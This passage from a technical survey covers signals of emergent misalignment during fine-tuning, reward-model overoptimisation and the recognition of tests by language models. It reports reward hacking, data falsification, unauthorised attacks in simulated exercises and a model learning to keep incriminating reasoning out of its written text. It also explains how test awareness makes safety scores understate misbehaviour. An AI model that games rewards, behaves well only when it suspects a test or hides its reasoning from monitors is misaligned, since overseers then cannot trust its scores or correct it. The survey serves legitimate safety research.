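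The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may also matter. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a rate that rises briefly and then falls linearly to zero, averaging about a tenth of its peak during the fifth epoch. Large early updates could disturb the model's refusals, and smaller later ones could let the model settle. A developer who trains for only one epoch under such a schedule will get a different model from the first checkpoint of a five-epoch run, because the learning rate in the one-epoch run falls to zero by the end of that epoch.

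However, a falling learning rate can't be the only reason for large early effects. Hawkins and colleagues kept the rate constant, trained separate versions for one and three epochs, and describe the safety effects as most acute after one epoch. But Fraser and colleagues found no early peak in their averaged curves. To find out why these results differ, researchers would need to vary one factor at a time on the same model, score every epoch, and continue well beyond the fifth.

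### Unsafe answers across the stages of OLMo 3

A developer's own training also moves safety scores up and down. OLMo 3 is useful for studying this because its developers released checkpoints from each stage. They trained an Instruct branch for ordinary use and a Think branch that writes out its reasoning, both from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Each branch went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Latif and colleagues tested all of these checkpoints on 436 SORRY-Bench requests and 1,200 AILuminate requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers.

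| Checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe on AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, supervised | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, supervised | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 15.3 |

In both branches, the unsafe rate dropped sharply with supervised fine-tuning and rose again with DPO. On AILuminate, the rise with DPO was about four standard errors in the Instruct branch and three in the Think branch, if the samples are treated as independent. On SORRY-Bench, it was less than two standard errors in both branches. The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. It lowered the rate on both benchmarks in the Think branch, but in the Instruct branch the rate fell on SORRY-Bench and rose slightly on AILuminate.

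Those last two changes in the Instruct branch are small enough to be noise. On SORRY-Bench, the drop from 5.3% to 3.9% is a change from 23 unsafe answers to 17. Latif and colleagues ran the supervised Instruct checkpoint twice with the same settings, always choosing the most likely token, and got 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, and 4.8% and 5.4% on AILuminate. The changes after reinforcement learning are only slightly larger than the differences between these two runs.

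The comparison can't establish that DPO makes models less safe, because each stage used different data as well as a different objective. For example, the preference pairs used for DPO might have rewarded detailed answers over refusals, and a different set of pairs could then have had the opposite effect with the same loss. Unsafe rates can also vary widely within one type of training. OLMo 3's developers trained five other checkpoints by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using different training tasks, and the checkpoints' unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for instruction following to 55.7% for general tasks.

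The test conditions varied too. Latif and colleagues gave the base model plain text to continue and the later checkpoints their usual chat format, so part of the large first drop may come from the change in format. They also let the Think models write up to 12,000 tokens and the Instruct models only 1,024. Some of the gap between the branches may come from reasoning during the test. When Latif and colleagues switched reasoning on in four Qwen3 models without changing the weights, unsafe answers became more common in all four, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the smallest increase was not statistically significant.

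Unlike the late fall in a bearing's kurtosis, these reversals may reflect real improvements and declines in safety, because each stage of OLMo 3 trained the model towards a new target. To isolate the effect of DPO, a developer would have to train copies of one supervised checkpoint on the same preference data, some with the DPO loss and others by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. The developer would also have to use several seeds and test all the copies under identical conditions.

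## When emergent misalignment appears and which signals mark its onset

Developers can see roughly when a model's behaviour changed by scoring every checkpoint, but this requires sampling many answers and having a judge score them. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that are easier to measure, computed from the training run itself, that would mark the start of emergent misalignment. Several of these signals peak during the change and then return to normal, so they can look the same in a model that has already become misaligned as in one that never changed.

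### Signals that peak during a change

The gradient norm, a common example, is the length of the gradient, or how steeply the training loss changes with the weights. In the simplest form of training, each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, so the norm measures how fast the model is changing. Once the model fits its training data, the norm is small again, whether the model learned to help people or to harm them.

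Suppose the share of misaligned answers, p, follows an S-shaped curve during training:

dp/dt = kp(1 − p)

where t counts training steps. With k = 0.2, the share climbs by 1.8 points per step at p = 0.1, by 5 points at p = 0.5, and by 1.8 points again at p = 0.9. Someone who knows only the speed can tell that a transition is under way but not whether the model is near its beginning or its end. Adding up the speeds doesn't help either, because a model that becomes misaligned and then recovers has a higher total than one that stays misaligned.

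The variance of a yes/no behaviour also rises and then falls. If each answer is misaligned with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.1, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 again at p = 0.9. A developer could estimate it without judging whether answers are harmful, by sampling two answers to each prompt and counting how often they take opposite positions. Two answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so a disagreement rate of 18% could come from a model that is misaligned in 10% of its answers or in 90% of them.

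The size of fluctuations over time can also peak. When a random disturbance pushes a stable system away from its usual state, the system returns at a rate *a*, and the variance of its fluctuations is proportional to 1/*a*. If the state gradually loses its stability, *a* shrinks, and the fluctuations grow larger and last longer. Physicists and ecologists call this critical slowing down and use it as an early warning of a transition. After the transition, the system settles into a new stable state, *a* recovers, and the variance falls.

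The peak can come after the event. *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations* (2026) tested such signals on simulated networks of oscillators that synchronize when their coupling is strong enough. The variance rose towards the transition and peaked around it, but in two networks one of the measures peaked slightly after it. Some transitions come without reliable warning. *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* (2024) describes two kinds, one due to chance and one to a sudden large change in a control parameter. Neither involves critical slowing down, and none of four signals reliably predicted either. Fine-tuning may resemble the sudden change, since the developer abruptly switches the training data.

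A signal that measures a model's position avoids the ambiguity about which side of the peak the model is on. For example, in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) track how far a model has moved along seven internal directions related to alignment.

### Onset in models trained on insecure code

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) dated the onset of emergent misalignment by scoring behaviour at successive checkpoints. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code for one epoch, about 40 steps, and trained a second copy of each on secure code. They gave the models 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and sampled three completions of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They counted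 only the difference between the two copies' scores as emergent misalignment, to exclude any decline that training on secure code would also cause.

Only the two largest instruction-following models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both seeds tried. Three others did so with one seed. For each of these seven runs, the table lists the last checkpoint without a statistically significant difference between the copies, and how much of the coding task the model had learned by then.

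| Run | Last safe step | Task learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 24 | 96.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 32 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 98.5 |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped training before it appeared with at least 90% of the task learned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training past the point where the model has learned its task.

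The dates in the table are approximate. A checkpoint counts as safe if the test finds no significant difference, so a smaller sample makes a model look safe for longer. If the gap between the copies grew by 0.1 points per step, a test that can detect a gap of 0.5 points would date the onset to step 5, and a test that needs a gap of 1 point would date it to step 10. The dates also vary with the seed. Qwen3-235B counted as safe until step 24 with one seed and only until step 12 with the other. The safe steps are all multiples of four, although the paper describes checkpoints every five steps.

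Another limitation of the task score is that it cannot rise above 100%. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 100% by step 8 and trained for about 32 more steps. It may have kept learning from the insecure code during those steps without any increase in the task score. The phrase "after the model has learned the task" may therefore mean only that the task score has stopped rising.

The onset also depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the analysis with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Truthfulness declined in 13 runs and the sentence completions worsened in seven, but only five runs showed both. In 11 of the 13, the model had learned nearly all of the task before its truthfulness fell. In the other two, both changes happened together. One of these was DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200, whose truthfulness was already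 declining around step 3, when it had learned 5.9% of the task, although its sentence completions counted as safe until step 36. With seed 100, the same model stayed truthful until step 20.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) similarly finds that the usual single misalignment rate varies with the judge, the threshold and the prompts. The rate captures the overall size of the change reasonably well, but a low rate can hide large shifts in particular behaviours. A date of onset therefore means little without the behaviour, the threshold and the number of answers it is based on.

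### Medical advice and hallucination as a precursor

Misalignment appears much earlier when the training data are closer to the test. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task. No model could be stopped after learning 90% of the task but before becoming misaligned. They attribute this to the direct overlap between advice that endangers patients and test questions about harm and safety. If so, some of the early rise reflects the trained task itself and can hardly be called emergent.

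Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tracked hallucination (inventing facts) and what they call evil (seeking to harm or manipulate people) during fine-tuning to see whether one could be an early sign of the other. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions of medical and mathematical data, and saved a checkpoint every two steps. GPT-4.1-mini scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 for each trait.

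In the medical runs with misaligned data, the hallucination score rose sharply from step 2 onward and peaked at about 95. The evil score began to rise at steps 14 to 16 and reached 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong run by step 20. Park and colleagues propose hallucination as an early warning that gives developers 18 to 22 checkpoints to act.

The reported dates imply a much shorter lead of 12 to 14 steps (from step 2 to steps 14–16), or six or seven checkpoints. Comparing the peaks doesn't give 18 to 22 either, since hallucination peaked between checkpoints 10 and 30 and evil between 15 and 40. The order of the two traits seems clear, but developers should not plan on the longer lead.

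In the mathematical runs, hallucination scores also rose above 60, but evil stayed below 0.75%. An alarm based on hallucination would have gone off in both domains and correctly indicated malicious behaviour in only one. Park and colleagues suggest that a model can hallucinate more just by relaxing habits imposed by alignment training, whereas malicious behaviour requires it to overturn safety training, which takes longer. They did not test this. A simpler possibility is that medical and mathematical data with wrong answers teach the model to give wrong answers, so the hallucination score mostly measures how well it has learned its task. That would explain why hallucination rises first, and why it rises even when malicious behaviour doesn't follow.

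The evil score would also be unreliable late in the medical runs. Coherence on the same prompts dropped by 25%, so a fall after the peak could come from garbled answers rather than recovery. Park and colleagues tested one small model and did not try stopping or correcting a run when hallucination rose, so it is still unknown how useful that rise is as a warning in practice.

### The case for a sharp transition

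Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that emergent misalignment appears abruptly. They used rank-1 LoRA, which restricts each update to a single pair of vectors and so makes the direction of learning easy to follow. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026), they found that models learn the directions responsible for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and that the transition is visible in both the weights and the behaviour.

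Turner and colleagues looked for this transition in the gradient norm and in the rotation of the LoRA vectors. To measure rotation at step t, they took the vector v at that step and compared it with its values five steps earlier and five steps later:

c(t) = cosine of the angle between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t).

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and c is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. After the turn, c goes back to −1, so, like the gradient norm, it can mark when the direction changed but not whether the model is now aligned.

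Noise can also raise c when the vector isn't turning. If a vector with many entries wanders at random, with independent steps, the two differences are unrelated and c is near 0. If it jitters independently around a fixed point, both differences contain the same random error in v(t), and c is near 0.5. A run that only slows down can therefore produce a rise in c that looks like a rotation. To avoid this, researchers leave out steps where the vector has hardly moved.

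Arnold and Lörch, also in 2025, measured behaviour more directly. They used order parameters, which physicists use to track which phase a system is in, and defined them in plain English as properties of the model's answers. According to Truong, several of these changed at about the same time, substantially later than the peak in the gradient norm. Truong therefore treats the peak as an early warning, but dating the misalignment by the peak would put it too early.

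Part of the lag and the abruptness may come from how researchers count misaligned answers. Suppose the alignment scores of a model's answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, and answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned. As the average score falls steadily from 75 to 60, 45 and 30, the share of misaligned answers rises from 0.1% to 2.3%, 16% and 50%. A gradient peak early in this decline would therefore come before the visible change in behaviour, even if both were part of the same gradual process.

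### A failed reproduction and a smoother curve

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same signals while alternating a model's training data. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, for about 700 steps each, and also ran the sequence in the opposite order. They used both a rank-1 and a rank-32 LoRA. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

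Training on risky advice made the model misaligned, but the gradient norm had no clear peak that marked the change, apart from one near step 200 that Rao and colleagues consider spurious. The gradient norm also spiked near step 700, when they switched the data to safe advice, and near step 1,400, when they switched it to risky advice, so the same signal accompanied changes in opposite directions.

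The rotation measure jumped near step 200 in the first phase but not in the later ones. After that it rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and the swings grew larger with each phase. Rao and colleagues found no match between the jump and the misalignment scores, but the rotations they plot come from the rank-1 run and the scores they cite for this comparison come from the rank-32 run. They also report no repeat runs with different seeds. Their results cast doubt on rotation as a general warning sign but can't rule out a sharp transition in the original experiments.

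Rao and colleagues also found that the speed of recovery depended on answer length, which is unrelated to safety. At first, the model realigned within 40 safe examples and then resisted becoming misaligned again, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, further risky training made the realigned model misaligned again. Anyone comparing onset times across datasets needs to check for differences of this kind.

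Other evidence suggests that misalignment grows gradually. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets and compared alignment scores with the training loss. In most cases misalignment grew roughly logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuations. They also varied the learning-rate schedule on the financial data, including schedules that repeatedly raise and lower the rate, and found no run with much better alignment at an equal or lower loss. In their experiments, how well the model had fitted the harmful data mattered more than how training had reached that fit.

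This finding can be reconciled with a sharp transition because the plots use different horizontal axes. If the loss drops quickly over 20 steps, misalignment that grows smoothly as loss falls will still jump on a plot against steps. Average scores also change more smoothly than counts of answers below a threshold. Loss can keep falling after a task score reaches its maximum, so misalignment that follows the loss could appear to start late in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. On balance, the evidence favours a gradual process that can look sudden, though nobody seems to have plotted all these measures for the same runs.

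### Early-warning statistics for new capabilities

Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, propose a general signal for the onset of new capabilities and use emergent misalignment as one test case. They reason that a new capability affects many examples at once, so the losses on those examples should start to fluctuate together before the capability works well.

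The developer picks a fixed set of probe examples and records the loss on each over a sliding window of training steps. A covariance matrix then shows which losses rise and fall together, and its eigenvalues λ give the strength of each separate pattern of joint movement. Hennick and Corlouer compute two numbers from them:

spectral heat capacity = variance of the eigenvalues

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

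Suppose there are 100 examples whose losses each have a variance of 1. If the losses fluctuate independently, every eigenvalue is 1, the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 100. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, one eigenvalue is 50.5 and the other 99 are 0.5. The heat capacity is then about 25 and the participation ratio about 4, because one shared pattern accounts for about half the total variance.

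Hennick and Corlouer prove that the heat capacity gives early warning of transitions with critical slowing down. They tested the method on simple linear networks, on two well-known transitions in small models (the formation of circuits that copy repeated text, and the delayed move from memorising examples to generalising), and on emergent misalignment. They already knew that a transition occurred in each setting, so these tests can show that the signal responds to real transitions, but a developer also needs to know how often it responds when nothing important is happening. For example, ordinary learning that lowers many losses together within the window would also raise the covariance.

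The signal also does not distinguish a useful skill from a harmful one, so the method is more useful for deciding when to test further than for measuring safety. The developer can inspect the top eigenvectors to see which examples moved together, then score the model's behaviour on similar prompts. The method misses any change that affects none of the probe examples.

### Misalignment that returned after suppression

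A model can also first become misaligned after the point where a normal training run would end. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment by suppressing the internal features that cause it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses one layer's activity as a combination of many features. They chose 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B that could produce misalignment when pushed one way and repair it when pushed the other way.

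During fine-tuning on bad financial advice, they added a penalty to the training loss. For features linked to misalignment when they are high, the penalty is

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activity, z₀ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model, and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. A mirror-image term covers features linked to misalignment when they are low. After one epoch, the misalignment rate was 40% without the penalty, 21% with λ = 1,000 and 2.8% with λ = 100,000, although at the highest strength 12% of answers were incoherent.

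When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually came back, even with strong penalties on the 20 features they had originally chosen. The model seems to have found other features at or before layer 20 that have the same effect. Replacing the activity at layer 20 with that of the original model while it wrote its answers removed the misalignment. The researchers also found further features that could control the behaviour, and penalising these together with the original 20 kept misalignment lower over the longer run. It is less likely that the original features changed their meaning, because the autoencoder still reconstructed the layer's activity well. Nor does the return seem to depend on later layers learning to work around the penalty, because it also happened when the researchers froze every layer after the 20th.

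The penalty holds the original 20 features close to their healthy values, so a developer who used them as an indicator could see a nearly flat curve while misalignment returned.

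## Scores that are optimised against or recognised as tests

Any score, like the features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised, can stop measuring what it was meant to measure once training optimises it. When a developer trains a model against a reward model, the reward rises and may keep rising after the answers have begun to get worse. A safety score can also improve because the model has learned to recognise the test.

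### A proxy and a gold standard

To find out when a rising reward stops tracking quality, researchers have to measure quality separately, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

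The proxy score was optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the proxy scores are used to update the weights. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy chose "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. From 100 answers, it chose a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. From 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's. The gold score shows a smooth peak only when averaged over many prompts.

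### KL divergence

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model's answers had moved from those of the starting model. If the new model gives answer y a probability of π(y), and the starting model gives it π₀(y), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ π(y) log[ π(y)/π₀(y) ].

The KL divergence of the new model from the starting model is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. It is zero when the two models are identical, and with natural logarithms it is measured in nats. If the new model always gave one answer that the starting model gave 1% of the time, the KL divergence would be log 100, or 4.6 nats.

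For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that the proxy scores below a given answer. For a random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n values has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹), which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the chosen answer that average is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

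This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

### Where the gold score peaks

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score, measured from the starting model's average:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial, not from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right close to that point.

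For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a height of β times that distance. It returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

The table uses the best-of-n formula with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

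| Answers per prompt, n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing from four, although the proxy score would be far higher. The curve is also flat near its peak, so going from 147 answers to 1,000 loses only 5% of the gain, and measurement noise could easily hide a drop that small.

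For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is 1.36 at d = 2.7 (7.4 nats), and the gain is gone at 55 nats. But KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it for the same change in score.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. A proxy may learn that longer answers are better, for example, and keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, which fits this explanation. Ordinary noise in the proxy would not make the gold score peak and then fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent normal noise of the same variance. An answer that the proxy rates 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score, and one rated 4 points above is 2 points above.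 The proxy exaggerates the gain, but the gold score still rises with the proxy score.

### What later experiments confirm and change

Reinforcement learning experiments show the same divergence, sometimes in a severe form. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps of ordinary training. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then dropped to 0.190 after one epoch and to zero after two. Restricting the updates to a few trusted directions delayed this, and with a single direction the proxy did not reach the same level within 400 steps. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a milder case in clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward rose steadily while scores on a separate benchmark for each task, also an indicator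 but not used in training, began to fall.

A peak is not inevitable within a run of normal length. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used a test environment with a flawed proxy reward and a true reward that played no part in training. Only two of eight models learned to exploit the flaw. Models first fine-tuned on data containing examples of exploitation all learned it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their legitimate performance stalled or got worse. Earlier training therefore affects whether the two rewards diverge.

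The exact shape of the curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well. The study used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

Developers also cannot rely on a fixed KL limit. Gao and colleagues found that models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, among Pythia models trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the 2.8-billion-parameter version was severely over-optimised at divergences that caused no immediate collapse in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion versions.

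More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They prove that, if quality is normally distributed across answers, the gain cannot exceed

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. With pM = 1,000, the data term is 7.6 nats, and optimising beyond that point cannot raise the ceiling.

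In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the highest gold score grew roughly as √(log M). If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as much data would raise the peak by about 40%. The formula is not settled, because for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost as well as its square root (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). They tested best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers, but did not train a model against the proxy or collect human preferences.

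A developer who measures true quality now and then can't assume that the first peak is the highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem that appears to justify stopping there. For any bounded measure of quality, according to the theorem, average true quality under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n increases or changes direction exactly once. This is too general. Suppose quality is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Average quality then rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, and is back at 0.63 by n = 1,000. The theorem does hold if quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases, but a developer can't check that from the proxy score alone.

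### When a model recognises the test

A model's behaviour can also depend on whether it believes someone is testing it. Suppose it recognises a share a of the test cases as tests, misbehaves at rate b in those cases, and misbehaves at rate m in the others. The measured rate is

(1 − a)m + ab.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 1% of the time when it does. As the share of tests it suspects grows from 2% to 50% and then 90%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 9.8% to 5.5% and then 1.9%, even though the model's behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is unchanged. The measured rate can even fall while behaviour outside tests gets worse. If the model's rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test rises from 10% to 15%, while the share of tests it suspects rises from 20% to 70%, the measured rate drops from 8.2% to 5.2%.

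Awareness can also have the opposite effect. A model that believes nothing around it is real may take risks it would avoid elsewhere, in which case b is larger than m and the test overstates the danger. A developer who doesn't know which rate is larger can't tell whether to correct the score up or down.

Test awareness seems to grow during training, although most evidence comes from what models write. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave OLMo 3 checkpoints 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and had GPT-5.4 look for signs of awareness in the responses. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of responses with any sign was 0.9% at the base checkpoint, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 3.8% after DPO and 6.1% at the final Think checkpoint. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the shares at the same stages were 0.5%, 3.7%, 2.5% and 3.2%.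 Changes this small could hardly explain the drop in unsafe answers after reinforcement learning in the smaller model's Think branch, unless that model is often aware of being tested without writing so.

Heidari and colleagues also looked for awareness of being tested that models don't state. They took pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used the average difference in the model's internal activity as a direction. In all six models, the position along this direction at the best layer separated ordinary conversations from test questions better than chance. But its correlation with whether a response mentioned a test was always below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction. Models may often recognise tests without saying so, or the direction may partly reflect the style of the prompts, since test questions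 and ordinary conversations differ in many ways. Pushing the models' activity towards the test side made them mention tests more often, so the direction has at least some connection with awareness.

### How developers correct for test awareness

The most direct correction is to exclude cases where the model mentions a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an example using 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued these tasks in a simulated environment, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73, a reduction of 53%. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI compared only the tasks where neither model showed awareness, the reduction was about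 57%.

Stated awareness therefore does not explain Astra's better result. The change from 53% to 57% means little, because with so few flags the 95% interval for the original reduction runs from roughly 30% to 70%, assuming the flags are independent. The comparison also can't rule out unstated awareness. Suppose a model recognises 60% of cases as tests but mentions it in only half of them, with m at 10% and b at 1% as before. Leaving out the cases where it mentions a test gives a rate of 6.1%, still well below 10%. Removing those cases may also leave an easier test, if the most tempting opportunities to misbehave are the easiest to recognise as tests.

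More realistic tests reduce the need for correction. OpenAI built its simulation from real tasks, then showed Sol pairs of real and simulated recordings and asked it to pick the real one. Sol mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI considers this figure more informative about test awareness than how often a model says it is being tested. Sol found the simulation fairly convincing, but Astra may notice different clues.

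Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment. Heidari and colleagues mention an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model because the model mentioned tests so often.

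The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it knows the targets are fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of how it would behave with real ones. But the institute notes that other developers' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before causing security incidents, so believing that an environment is simulated does not make a model safe.

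Anthropic has tried inhibiting a model's internal representations of being tested. A passage from its system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that this made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other behaviour. Ordinary tests may therefore understate misuse. But Anthropic also suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request, even from a real user. In that case, the intervention would disable a safeguard that works in ordinary use, and the higher rate of cooperation would be misleading. According to thezvi, the method also reduced stated awareness of testing more than unstated awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports a similar result for Claude Mythos Preview, which still misbehaved less after steering than two earlier models did without it.

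These corrections can show how sensitive a result is to the test awareness that researchers detect or suppress, but not how often the model misbehaves in real use, because that depends on awareness the researchers miss and on situations they did not test. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes rates of test awareness as significant and says the model does not always put this awareness into words.

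Stated awareness may also become a worse indicator as training continues. OpenAI tracks over training how often Astra reasons about its graders or monitors and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines a test. It does this partly because such reasoning may stop appearing legibly in the text. OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning Astra became better at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the rate of stated awareness rose and then fell, the fall could mean that the model recognised fewer tests or that it wrote less about the ones it recognised.

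## Methods for combining indicators

Because a fall in a single indicator is ambiguous, engineers often read several together or merge them into one health indicator. A typical reason, given in *An Unsupervised Framework for Dynamic Health Indicator Construction* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), is that RMS follows the trend of bearing damage but misses early faults, while kurtosis detects early faults but does not follow the trend. An indicator that combines them should do both, but with the usual calculations it can also rise and then fall.

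The mixture model of a damaged bearing, with knocks ten times as loud as the background (r = 100), can serve as a test case. Suppose that healthy readings (mean ± standard deviation) are 3 ± 0.3 for kurtosis and 1 ± 0.1 for RMS relative to its baseline, and that the two vary independently.

### Standardised sums

The simplest method needs only the healthy mean μ and standard deviation σ of each indicator. It converts every reading x to

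z = (x − μ)/σ

and adds or averages the results. Without this step, the indicator with the largest numbers dominates. For example, *From Noise to Prognosis* (2026), a study of gears in aircraft drivetrains, averages the total amplitude at certain fault-related frequencies with the share of the spectrum that lies at those frequencies. The share cannot exceed 1. If the amplitude rose from 10 to 20 and the share from 0.2 to 0.8, the average would rise by 5.3, of which the share would contribute only 0.3.

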